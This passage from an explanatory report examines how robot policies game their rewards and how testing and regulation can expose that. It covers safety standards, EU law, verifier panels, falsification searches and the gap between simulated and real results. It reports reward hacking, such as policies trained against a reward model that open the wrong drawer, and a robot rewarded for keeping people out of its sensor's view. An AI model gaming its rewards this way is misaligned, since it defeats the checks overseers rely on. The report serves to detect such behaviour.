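| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to stop the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A network that helps diagnose a faulty sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety-related system; at B1 the resulting function can decide automatically, at B2 it can't | A tool that helps engineers design a stop function |
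| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A policy that often triggers protective stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because the two are well separated | A policy that chooses a drawer behind a fully independent safety layer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods. For Class III, even additional methods can't satisfy the properties that safety requires. According to the report, most deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

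Existing standards are enough at level D, whatever the class. At every other level, the report identifies no adequate way to reduce the risk from Class III technology, so a maker has a strong incentive to place a vision-language-action model at level D. But the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A policy that has learned to keep moving until a protective stop intervenes fits that description. An assessor who applied the scheme carefully would have to ask how often the policy triggers the safety layer, and the answer could reveal gaming even if nobody had examined the reward. The AI may continue to learn after installation only at level D.

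The passage on reward hacking describes an AI system that sweeps a camera across an area and earns reward for detecting people. It learns to follow the people it has already found, so it may miss critical events elsewhere. The report suggests two countermeasures. An independent system could check the reward the main system claims and adapt to the ways it games that reward. Alternatively, developers could train a separate reward function in advance, based only on the desired outcome and with no direct connection to the main system.

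The drawer experiment suggests that the separate reward function may not be enough, because a second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake. Robometer was a separate network with its own earlier training, yet it gave a reward for the wrong drawer.

The report also warns that a vague specification makes it hard even to define a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. "Tidy the kitchen" is an extreme example, because an assessor can't decide which motions to guard against without knowing what the robot may pick up.

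ISO and its partner organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are preparing a successor that sets requirements, the technical specification TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists three areas in the specification's scope: AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. BSI adds that it will include details on machine learning. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that Part 3, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The public scope covers risk factors and methods in general terms but doesn't mention reward hacking, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 passage will become a requirement.

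### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess before sale, so makers can't simply declare conformity themselves. Two of these categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

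The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that most models stop learning before they go on sale. If the term covers only models that continue to learn in use, a maker could install a trained person detector without the compulsory outside assessment. There is a reasonable argument that the term also covers models that have stopped learning. One of the regulation's grounds for putting a risky category on the strict list is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and a neural network can be just as hard to assess after its training has ended.

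Even on the wider reading, these two categories cover only systems that ensure safety functions, so they exclude a policy that chooses which drawer to open. The machine as a whole must still meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, one of which bars self-evolving control systems from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An arm that pulls the wrong drawer might breach this requirement if the maker had defined its task as opening the drawer that the user names, but it would comply if the maker had written "opens cabinet drawers".

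The regulation doesn't apply to household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, which probably excludes most robot vacuum cleaners. A two-armed home robot is a harder case because people may disagree about whether it is an appliance.

The AI Act adds separate requirements for high-risk AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed when these requirements apply and how they apply to machinery. Uses that the AI Act lists individually, such as some biometric systems, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and high-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Robot Today still gives the previous date for these products, August 2027.

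The AI Act's detailed requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until they apply, an outside body will therefore assess a self-evolving safety component mainly against the general requirements for machinery. Until the EU adopts machinery standards for high-risk AI, makers can follow the standards written for the AI Act and be presumed to meet the AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI exist yet and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

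The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The documentation rules require a maker to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. If the Commission includes this in the new requirements, an assessor will have a reason to ask about the training objective. The answer could still be uninformative. For example, "The policy maximises the estimated probability of success" accurately describes the Robometer reward but doesn't mention the wrong drawer. The assessor would also have to ask which failures the reward model scores highly.

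It is also uncertain how many robot policies these requirements will cover. Under the Omnibus, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A policy for lifting heavy loads could meet the second condition. However, under the Omnibus's preamble, AI intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't fulfil a safety function, and a maker could describe almost any task policy in those terms.

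The table compares the instruments as of October 2026. The last column is based only on the public scope for ISO 25785-1 and TS 22440, and on the secondary accounts above for ISO 13482 and the Chinese system.

| Instrument | Status | What it examines | Could an assessor see gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Hazards of balancing robots in workplaces | Only if it leads to dangerous behaviour in the assessment |
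| IEEE humanoid framework | Published in September 2025; not a standard | Gaps in existing standards | No, because it involves no assessment |
| ISO 13482 revision | Moving into final approval in May 2026 | Hazards, risks and intended uses of personal care robots | Only if the assessor thinks to look, because it has no test method |
| China's HEIS system | Released in February 2026 | AI models and data, intelligence level, safety and task success | Unclear; a success rate could hide it |
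| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024; advisory | The role of AI in safety and how well engineers can check it | Yes, but nobody has to follow it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 | AI in safety functions, and safety functions that guard AI | Unclear from the public scope |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The whole machine, with an outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems | Possibly in a safety system; in a task policy, mainly if the robot exceeds its defined task |
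| AI Act requirements for machinery | Due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | Risk management, documentation and monitoring of high-risk AI | Possibly, if makers must document the training objective |

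## Which tests can expose gaming before approval?

Most of these rules let the assessor decide how to look for gaming. Repeating the maker's test won't reveal it, because a robot that games a specification passes that test. The assessor has to add something new, such as an outside measurement, a second opinion, a search for the worst case or a changed scene.

### Measuring the outcome with separate instruments

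The most direct test is to measure the outcome with an instrument that played no part in training. A motion-capture system uses cameras around the room to track markers on the robot and nearby objects, and a force plate measures how hard something presses on it. In the invented Roomba example, force sensors in the skirting board would register about 60 knocks during ten minutes of reversing, while the bumper would register none. Bird and Layzell similarly used an oscilloscope to expose their faulty circuits.

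It is better to record a measurement, such as how far a drawer opened, than just a pass or fail. In the drawer experiment, an attempt counted as a wrong-object failure only if the middle drawer didn't open far enough. *CriticHack* therefore also reports the share of all attempts, including successful ones, that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. After training against Robometer in simulation, that share rose by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for wrong-object failures. The other 4.8 points came from attempts that opened both drawers and counted as successes. If success had also required the upper drawer to move no more than 20 mm, Robometer training would have raised the success rate by about 5.4 points instead of 10.2, and the control reward would have raised it by about 10.5 points instead of 13.9.

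An independent record also shows where the reward model goes wrong. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On one set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded this threshold in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of successes.

The 20 mm cutoff is a choice, and a maker could choose a cutoff that hides a problem. The researchers repeated the count with cutoffs from 5 to 40 mm, and the effect remained. An assessor can ask for the same check if the maker has kept the raw measurements.

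These measurements take almost no effort in simulation, where the software already tracks every position. On hardware, someone has to install and calibrate the instruments, then run the trials one at a time. The instruments also detect only what they are set up to measure, so position sensors on three drawers won't show that the arm brushed against someone's hand.

### Asking several verifiers

Some outcomes are hard to measure with an instrument, such as whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly, so developers need a verifier that can judge them. Wan and colleagues compare verifiers by their availability and credibility. A verifier is more available if its verdicts require fewer resources, come earlier in an attempt and can be given more often. It is more credible if a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task.

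The survey by Wan and colleagues sorts verifiers into four families: people, written rules, trained networks, and signals that the robot's own model already computes, such as its uncertainty. A person is slow and expensive but can judge the task itself. The policy's uncertainty is available at every moment with almost no extra computation, but it can be low even while the policy is failing. Wan and colleagues find that credibility falls as availability rises across the four families.

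This pattern describes how the methods work rather than a measured relationship, and it applies only partly in simulation. A simulator can check a written rule about drawer positions easily and exactly. On a real robot, the same rule depends on a perception system that estimates the positions and sometimes gets them wrong.

The trade-off gives developers a reason to train on cheap verifiers and keep more credible ones for testing. Wan and colleagues propose a protocol for this. At each stage of training, the tester takes the executions that the training verifier passed, gives them to a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against, and reports the fraction that the panel rejects. The tester can also compare how much the two scores rose between the start and end of training:

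confirmed share = (rise in panel score) / (rise in training verifier's score).

For example, if the training verifier's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the panel's from 0.30 to 0.40, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. A negative share means the panel scores the trained policy below the original one. The survey recommends reporting both rises alongside the share, because the share becomes unstable when the training verifier's score has hardly changed.

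The survey cites a 2026 language-model experiment but doesn't test this protocol on a robot. In that experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues found that training against a weak verifier produced gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and the discrepancy grew as training continued.

The drawer experiment happens to test a one-member panel. The researchers used Robometer to score some policies that had trained only against the other reward model, RoboReward-8B. Robometer's average score rose by 0.057 for these policies and by 0.062 for policies trained on the simulator's own measurement. But training raised wrong-object failures by 11.6 points in the RoboReward group and by only 1.6 points in the other, so Robometer's scores hardly reflected the difference in failures.

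A panel of verifiers improves on a single verifier only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three verifiers wrongly accepts 20% of gamed executions. All three will accept the same gamed execution 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. A tester should therefore combine different kinds of verifier, for instance a learned reward model, a person, and a rule that checks every drawer's position.

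Adding human reviewers to the panel makes it slower and more expensive. If a person reviews 100 randomly chosen executions that the training verifier passed and finds no gaming, up to about 3% of such executions could still involve gaming, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 reviews, again with no gaming found.

The tester also has to measure the panel's errors on the trained policy's behaviour. Error rates measured before training may no longer apply, because training pushes the policy towards executions that a verifier scores too highly. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on executions from both the first and last stages of training. If the maker starts tuning the policy to raise its scores from the panel, the panel becomes another training verifier.

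### Searching for a violation

Ordinary trials may never include the situation in which a robot breaks a rule. Falsification is an automated search for such a situation. It needs a requirement that a program can score behavior against, and engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time.

Each requirement yields a margin, which is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when a run violates it. The size of the margin shows how close the run came to the boundary. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of a table. If it closes at 0.10 m, the margin is 0.15 m, and if it closes at 0.30 m, the margin is −0.05 m.

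A program calculates the margin of a complicated requirement from the margins of its simpler parts. For "A and B", it takes the smaller of the two margins, and for "A or B", it takes the larger. For "always A", it takes the smallest margin of A over a period, and for "eventually A", it takes the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of the margins for "not A" and for B.

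Consider the rule that whenever a person is within 1 m, the robot's speed falls to 0.25 m/s or less within 0.5 s. Write d for the distance to the person and v for the robot's speed. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", the rule is

□( d ≤ 1 → ◇[0, 0.5] v ≤ 0.25 ),

and its margin is the smallest value over all times t of

max( d(t) − 1, 0.25 − lowest speed between t and t + 0.5 ).

The table gives two invented runs, sampled every quarter of a second. Distance and speed stay constant after the last sample.

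| Time (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person (m) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Speed in compliant run (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Speed in violating run (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The person is first inside 1 m in the sample at 0.5 s, when d − 1 is −0.2. In the compliant run, the lowest speed over the next half second is 0.2 m/s, so the speed term is 0.05. That is the larger of the two terms, and no other sample gives a smaller value, so the run's margin is 0.05. In the violating run, the lowest speed over the same half second is 0.4 m/s. The speed term is −0.15, which is larger than −0.2, so the margin is −0.15.

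These margins mix metres with metres per second, so engineers may rescale the terms before comparing runs. Rescaling doesn't change whether a margin is positive or negative.

A program can search for violations by simulating a run, computing the margin by which the robot meets a safety rule, and repeating the simulation under conditions chosen to shrink that margin, until the margin is negative or time runs out. Suppose a robot must slow to 0.25 m/s within half a second of a person arriving, and it takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It can lose 0.8 m/s in that half second, so it breaks the rule if it is moving faster than 1.05 m/s when the person arrives. If that happens in one of every 200 random trials, a tester who runs 200 trials has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A search can find the violation sooner because the margin shrinks as the robot's speed when the person arrives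 increases.

In real problems, the margin is generally non-smooth and non-convex because of the nested minima and maxima and the complexity of the simulation, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Searches therefore often use heuristic methods, which can stop at a small positive margin even though a violation exists elsewhere.

A standard test problem for falsification is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, in which the search chooses the throttle and brake over time. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) ran the tool S-TaLiRo on four requirements for such a car. The search used 2,000 simulated runs on each of three requirements and stopped after 307 on the fourth, presumably because it had found a violation.

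Tests of a kitchen robot have to search many more conditions, because the objects, people, lighting and wording of the instruction can all vary. Wan and colleagues describe a related tool, Provael, an open-source program that attacks vision-language-action models in simulation and uses a fixed rule to check whether the robot enters an unsafe region. It also reports how often the rule flags a run with no attack, which was 2 of 50 runs (4%) for the one policy measured so far. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an attack that "succeeded" in 10% of runs might have had no effect.

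Testers can also search for executions that a learned verifier wrongly accepts. Training against that verifier does nearly the same thing by accident. Wan and colleagues report that robotics researchers have not yet run such a search.

Falsification can't find behaviour that the formula permits. A robot can satisfy the speed rule as written by slowing to 0.25 m/s for an instant every half second and speeding up in between. No search will report this robot, because its margin is never negative. A stricter rule would require the robot's speed to be 0.25 m/s or less whenever a person has been within 1 m for the whole of the last half second.

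### Rules that pass because they never apply

Suppose a third robot's sensor faces away from the person. The sensor reports its maximum range of 5 m throughout, and the robot keeps moving at 1 m/s. With the detected distance, d − 1 is always 4, so the margin is 4. With the distance measured by an external camera, the margin is lowest when the person is 0.6 m away. The distance term is then −0.4 and the speed term is −0.75, so the margin is −0.4.

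| Run | Margin on detected distance | Margin on externally measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes in time | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brakes too slowly | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sensor faces away, never brakes | 4 | −0.4 |

On its own sensor's data, the robot that never brakes has a margin 80 times as large as the one that brakes in time. Training a policy to maximise this margin would therefore favour keeping people out of the sensor's view. A falsification search on the same data would not help, because the margin stays at 4 while the person is out of view, leaving the search no slope to follow.

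A vacuity check looks for runs that pass a rule only because the rule's condition never occurred. For a rule of the form "if A then B", Dokhanchi and colleagues use a program to check whether A ever happened during the run. If it didn't, the run doesn't show whether the robot would have responded correctly. The check takes little computation because it reads the recorded data only one more time.

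In the transmission experiment, one requirement forbade the gearbox from going from second gear to first and back to second within 2.5 seconds. The car never made the initial shift from second to first in 1,989 of the 2,000 runs, so only 11 runs tested the rule. If n randomly chosen runs test a rule and all comply, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 0.15% for 2,000 runs but 24% for 11. The runs came from a search rather than a random sample, so these limits are only a rough guide, but they show that even a large number of vacuous passes provides little evidence. Two of the other requirements had 1,994 and 1,996 vacuous runs out of 2,000.

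A formula can also be faulty before anyone tests it. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds a car's speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One person trained in formal logic wrote

◇[0, 30]( v > 100 → □[0, 20] v > 100 ).

This requires only some moment at which "if the speed is above 100, it stays there" is true. Any moment with a speed of 100 or less meets this requirement. If the speed is never 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, it stays above 100 from the start, which also meets it. Every car therefore satisfies the formula, including one that never moves. The correct version replaces the arrow with "and".

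One of the four transmission requirements, as printed, has a similar flaw. Its written description requires the car to exceed a speed of 80 within 10 seconds and to keep its engine speed below 4,500 from then on, but the formula again has an arrow in place of "and". The car in this test problem starts at rest, so it satisfies the formula at the first instant, whatever it does later, and more searching wouldn't have found a violation.

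Dokhanchi and colleagues also ran automated checks on 87 formulas written by volunteers, most of them engineers from a university or industry. The checks found faults in 19 formulas (22%). Five were always true or always false, nine had a redundant condition, and five contained a part that made no difference. Some checks took seconds, but one took 11 hours. The other 68 formulas passed but could still have been wrong, because a formula that limits the robot's speed to 2.5 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s has no logical fault for the checks to find.

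Checking whether a rule ever applied is only a minimum, since it may have applied just once or twice. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the number of violations by the number of times each rule applied. If one robot drops 5 objects in 50 grasps and another drops 10 in 1,000, the second has more violations but drops objects at a tenth of the rate. They tested seven robot policies in two simulated environments, using rules such as "a released object must settle safely". They ran each policy 50 times per task, or 2,500 times for a policy tested on all 50 kitchen tasks.

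Collisions were the most frequent violation by count. But in the kitchen tasks, unstable releases were about as likely per opportunity, although the robots released objects far less often. A policy could game this per-opportunity rate by repeatedly picking up and releasing something harmless, so a tester should report both the number of violations and the number of opportunities.

Huang and colleagues take object positions and contacts directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them from sensor data, and a contact that its sensors missed would count as neither a violation nor an opportunity. A tester can detect such omissions by staging the event. If a person walks up to the robot ten times and the log shows seven approaches, the test has exposed three missed detections, even if the robot responded correctly to the other seven.

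### Changing the scene or the instruction

If a tester suspects that a policy relies on a shortcut, they can change the scene so that the shortcut and the instruction lead to different actions. For example, a policy might pull whichever drawer is already ajar. It passes every trial if the named drawer is always the one ajar. The tester can instead name the upper or the middle drawer and, independently, leave either one ajar. The policy then passes only when the named drawer is the one ajar, so its success rate falls from 100% to 50%. If the tester changes only the name of the drawer and the robot still pulls the same one, the policy is ignoring that part of the instruction.

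A test has to change one thing at a time to reveal the cause of a robot's behavior. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a simulated safety benchmark for manipulation, keeps the goal, the robot, the cameras and the meaning of the safety rules fixed while it changes other parts of the scene. A tester can then trace any change in success or safety to one factor.

Which change a tester makes matters as much as how many trials they run. In the cube-stacking task, training against Robometer made wrong stacks more common in only one of the three arrangements that *CriticHack* compared. A tester who used only one of the other two would have found nothing wrong with the reward model.

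A drop in success after a change doesn't prove that the policy was gaming. Dimmer lighting, for example, may make the drawer harder to see. A tester should therefore look at how the robot fails. If it misses the handle, it probably lacks skill, but if it smoothly opens the wrong drawer, that choice shows what it was following. It also helps to include a comparable change that shouldn't matter if the suspicion is right, such as repainting the cabinet.

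Testing every combination of suspected shortcut cues takes many more trials with each cue added. Five cues with two settings each give 32 combinations, or 1,280 trials at 40 per combination. Testing a baseline and then changing each cue separately takes only 240 trials, but it can miss a policy that fails only when two cues change together.

### Someone has to name what is missing

All these tests work only if someone names an outcome or quantity that the original specification left out. If nobody thinks about the glass beside the pot, nobody will attach a sensor to it, ask a panel about it, put it in a formula or move it between trials. The pre-training check in the drawer experiment had the same limit.

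Recording more quantities can reduce this dependence. In simulation, a program can log every object's position and every contact, then flag whatever changed between the starting policy and the trained one. With 50 independent quantities and a 5% significance threshold, it would flag 2.5 of them on average even if training had changed nothing, so the tester needs a second set of trials to check each finding. A log like this would have shown that Li and colleagues' robot had switched from lifting the can to pushing it, but someone would still have had to decide whether that change mattered to the owner.

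## Why does a good score in simulation not show that a robot is safe?

A simulated benchmark usually reports how often a policy completes its tasks. According to Wan and colleagues, the manipulation benchmarks LIBERO and CALVIN use a program that checks whether the final state meets the goal and returns true or false. *RoboLab* (2026) tests each policy only ten times per task, which leaves a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about single tasks.

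Approving a robot requires evidence that it will rarely hurt anyone over years of use, around people and in places that weren't in the test. A success rate in simulation is weak evidence of this. If a robot puts a cup on the right shelf, the run counts as a success even if its arm swung through the space where somebody's head might be. Waiting for a person to move can make the robot run out of time, which counts as a failure.

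Scores can also drop within the simulator when conditions are unfamiliar. In *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark from the robot company X Square Robot, the best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of runs in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

### Where simulated physics differs

Simplified physics can create a loophole that exists only in simulation, so a trick that worked there fails on hardware. It can also hide a loophole that a real robot could use. Simulators differ in what they leave out, so this table describes common simplifications. Most of its examples are illustrative.

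| Physical factor | Common simplification | Effect on loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Approximate forces between surfaces | Creates one if objects slide too easily or pass through each other; real surfaces close it |
| Delay | Commands take effect at once | Creates one for a policy that brakes at the last instant; real delay closes it, possibly through a collision |
| Sensor noise | Exact positions and clean images | Hides one that depends on a blind spot or false reading; real noise closes one that needs exact readings |
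| Wear | Parts stay new | Hides the cost of fast, jarring motions that loosen a gripper over months |
| Heat | Motors always deliver full torque | Creates one for constant full effort; a real motor's thermal cut-out closes it, perhaps in the middle of a lift |
| Payload | A few known weights | Hides one in which the robot saves time by braking late, which is safe only with a light load |
| Battery state | Constant voltage | Hides one in which a walking robot relies on bursts of power that a low battery can't supply |
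| Falls | The run ends and the robot resets | Hides the harm when a policy accepts occasional falls in exchange for speed |
| Human reactions | No people, or people who follow a script | Creates one if simulated people always step aside; hides one if real people give way to a robot that crowds them |

Even a small omission from a simulation, such as the payload, can matter. With a fixed braking force F, a mass m moving at speed v stops in a distance of mv²/(2F). If an arm with a moving mass of 9 kg picks up a 5 kg load, that distance grows by a factor of 14/9, or 56%. A policy that learned to brake as late as possible with an empty gripper would then stop too late.

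Some of these quantities are hard to get right even with effort. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) lists centre of mass, inertia and friction among the properties that make a real scene difficult to copy accurately. Real trials also vary in ways nobody controls. The same robot can succeed and then fail from the same starting position because the lighting or the placement of an object changed slightly.

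*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) documented a loophole of this kind in a public competition where simulated robots had to reach a goal inside a building. The simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it. The scoring program then measured each step as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall, so a robot could record a path shorter than the shortest real one. Policies learned to exploit this. The trick fails on a real robot because its bump sensors make it stop at the wall.

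The researchers scanned a real room and ran nine policies in both the room and its simulated copy, with 405 runs in each. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.18, where 1 means they rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. After the researchers turned off sliding in the simulator and searched for the best noise setting, the correlation was 0.844.

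That search tried 22 combinations of settings and chose the best one using the same nine policies, so 0.844 is probably too high. With only nine policies, the 95% intervals are also wide. By a standard approximation, they are roughly 0.41 to 0.97 for the higher correlation and −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower one.

A simulator can assume better sensors than the real robot has. In the same experiment, the simulated robot was given its exact position. The real robot's position estimate, based on wheel and motion sensors, was off by about 40 cm on average, but the robot had to stop within 20 cm of the goal to succeed. The researchers replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 cm.

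### How well do simulated scores predict real ones?

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common robot test scenes, to measure how closely simulated performance tracks real performance in manipulation. They matched the simulated arm's motion to recordings of the real one and pasted real backgrounds into the simulated images. Over about 1,500 runs, they found a strong correlation between the two. They aimed to show developers which of two policies is better, not to replace real tests.

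*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a later comparison, was less favourable. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed one aspect of the tests at a time and compared each simulator's ranking of the five models with their ranking on the real arm. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

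| Simulator | Lighting and image quality | Object layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed but gave no useful ranking when the lighting changed. SIMPLER's low average shows that a simulator that performs well with one group of policies may not perform well with another. It doesn't refute the developers' own result, which came from other policies and robots.

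The comparison is fairly noisy. Two unrelated rankings of five policies have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Each real success rate came from about 45 runs, which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, so some of the real rankings may be wrong too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

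Other recent studies report higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a correlation of 0.96. It had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and those correlations were positive but less certain. *X2Real* reports 0.84 for a single model trained only on real data, which doesn't test whether the benchmark can rank different models. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but each came from only three policies, which random guessing would put in the right order one time in six.

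Simulated scores tend to correlate poorly with real ones when the simulation doesn't match the scene or the material. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between scores on an existing benchmark and scores on real robots, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. A simulation built to resemble the real set-up reached 0.895. For routing a rope, which bends and stretches, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) measured a correlation of only 0.237 with a standard simulator.

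All these figures measure success at a task. Even if they measured harm, a high correlation would not be enough to approve a robot. If every policy injured people ten times as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation would be a perfect 1, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. A developer could still pick the safest policy, but an assessor who took the simulated injury rate as the real one would underestimate it by a factor of ten. In *DREAM*, the simulation ranked all three policies correctly but mostly understated their success by 7 to 14 percentage points.

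### Adding a few real trials

If a simulator is consistently too optimistic, a tester can measure the error in a few real trials and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run the policy in n real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then in N further simulated scenes. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average score is

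(average of N simulated scores) + (average of n differences, real score − simulated score).

For example, if a policy averages 0.80 in simulation and scores 0.16 lower in the real scenes than in their simulated copies, the estimate is 0.64. SureSim also computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true average with a chosen probability, even with small samples and bad simulators.

A bad simulator makes the interval wider, however. Write σ_Y and σ_f for the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ for their correlation across paired scenes. The differences have variance σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f, and the simulator helps only if this is smaller than σ_Y², the variance of the real scores alone. That requires

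ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y),

or a correlation above 0.5 if real and simulated scores vary equally.

The experiments fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues had a real arm pick and place about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used 60 paired evaluations at a time. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Narrowing it that much without simulation would have required over 25% more hardware trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, simulation saved just over 20% of the trials.

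They then dropped the starting position where the second policy did worst, leaving three. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The robot, simulator and objects were the same, so most of the earlier correlation seems to have come from one position that was hard both in simulation and in reality.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid the need for paired scenes. Their method tests every possible value μ of the robot's true average score by betting against it. Each bet starts with one unit of money. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators helps to choose a stake λ, and after the trial produces a score y, the method multiplies the money by

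1 + λ(y − μ).

If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so the method rejects any μ for which the money reaches 20. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. Misleading simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but the guarantee still holds because only real trials change the money.

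Chen and Weng tried this method on a humanoid following movement commands, a four-legged robot struck by a swinging pendulum, and recorded data from a mobile arm inserting pegs. Across these tests and others on artificial data, their intervals were on average about half as wide as those from other methods. With ten or fewer real trials, they were only about 10% narrower.

Both guarantees cover only one policy. A companion note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), begins with "a fixed policy, controller, or robotic system", because the real trials have to be samples of that system's behaviour, and trials of an earlier version are not. SureSim's correction also depends on the policy. If a developer retrains the policy in the example above and its simulated average rises from 0.80 to 0.92, the old correction implies a real average of 0.76. But the simulated score may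 have risen because the new policy uses a grip that works only with simulated friction. The real average could still be 0.64, or lower, and only new real trials would reveal it.

The guarantees also cover only the kinds of scene the tester sampled and the score the tester chose. Badithela and colleagues gave half marks for a successful grasp and full marks for completing the task, so an interval around the average score does not show whether the arm might hit someone.

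### Counting hours without harm

The formula that gave an upper limit in the car-transmission experiment also applies to harm. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no harm, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is about

3/n.

A robot could therefore complete 120 trials without causing harm, as many as each policy in the drawer experiment had on the real arm, and still cause harm in up to 2.5% of trials. At that upper rate, a robot that performs the task 40 times a day would cause harm once a day on average.

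The bound assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. Suppose the 120 trials took place in 12 sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between trials in the same session. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which leaves about 32 effective trials and a bound of about 9%.

The same calculation applies to hours of use. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about 3 million hours without harm. Running nonstop, one robot would take about 342 years to reach that total, and 100 robots would take about 3.4 years. If harm occurs once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

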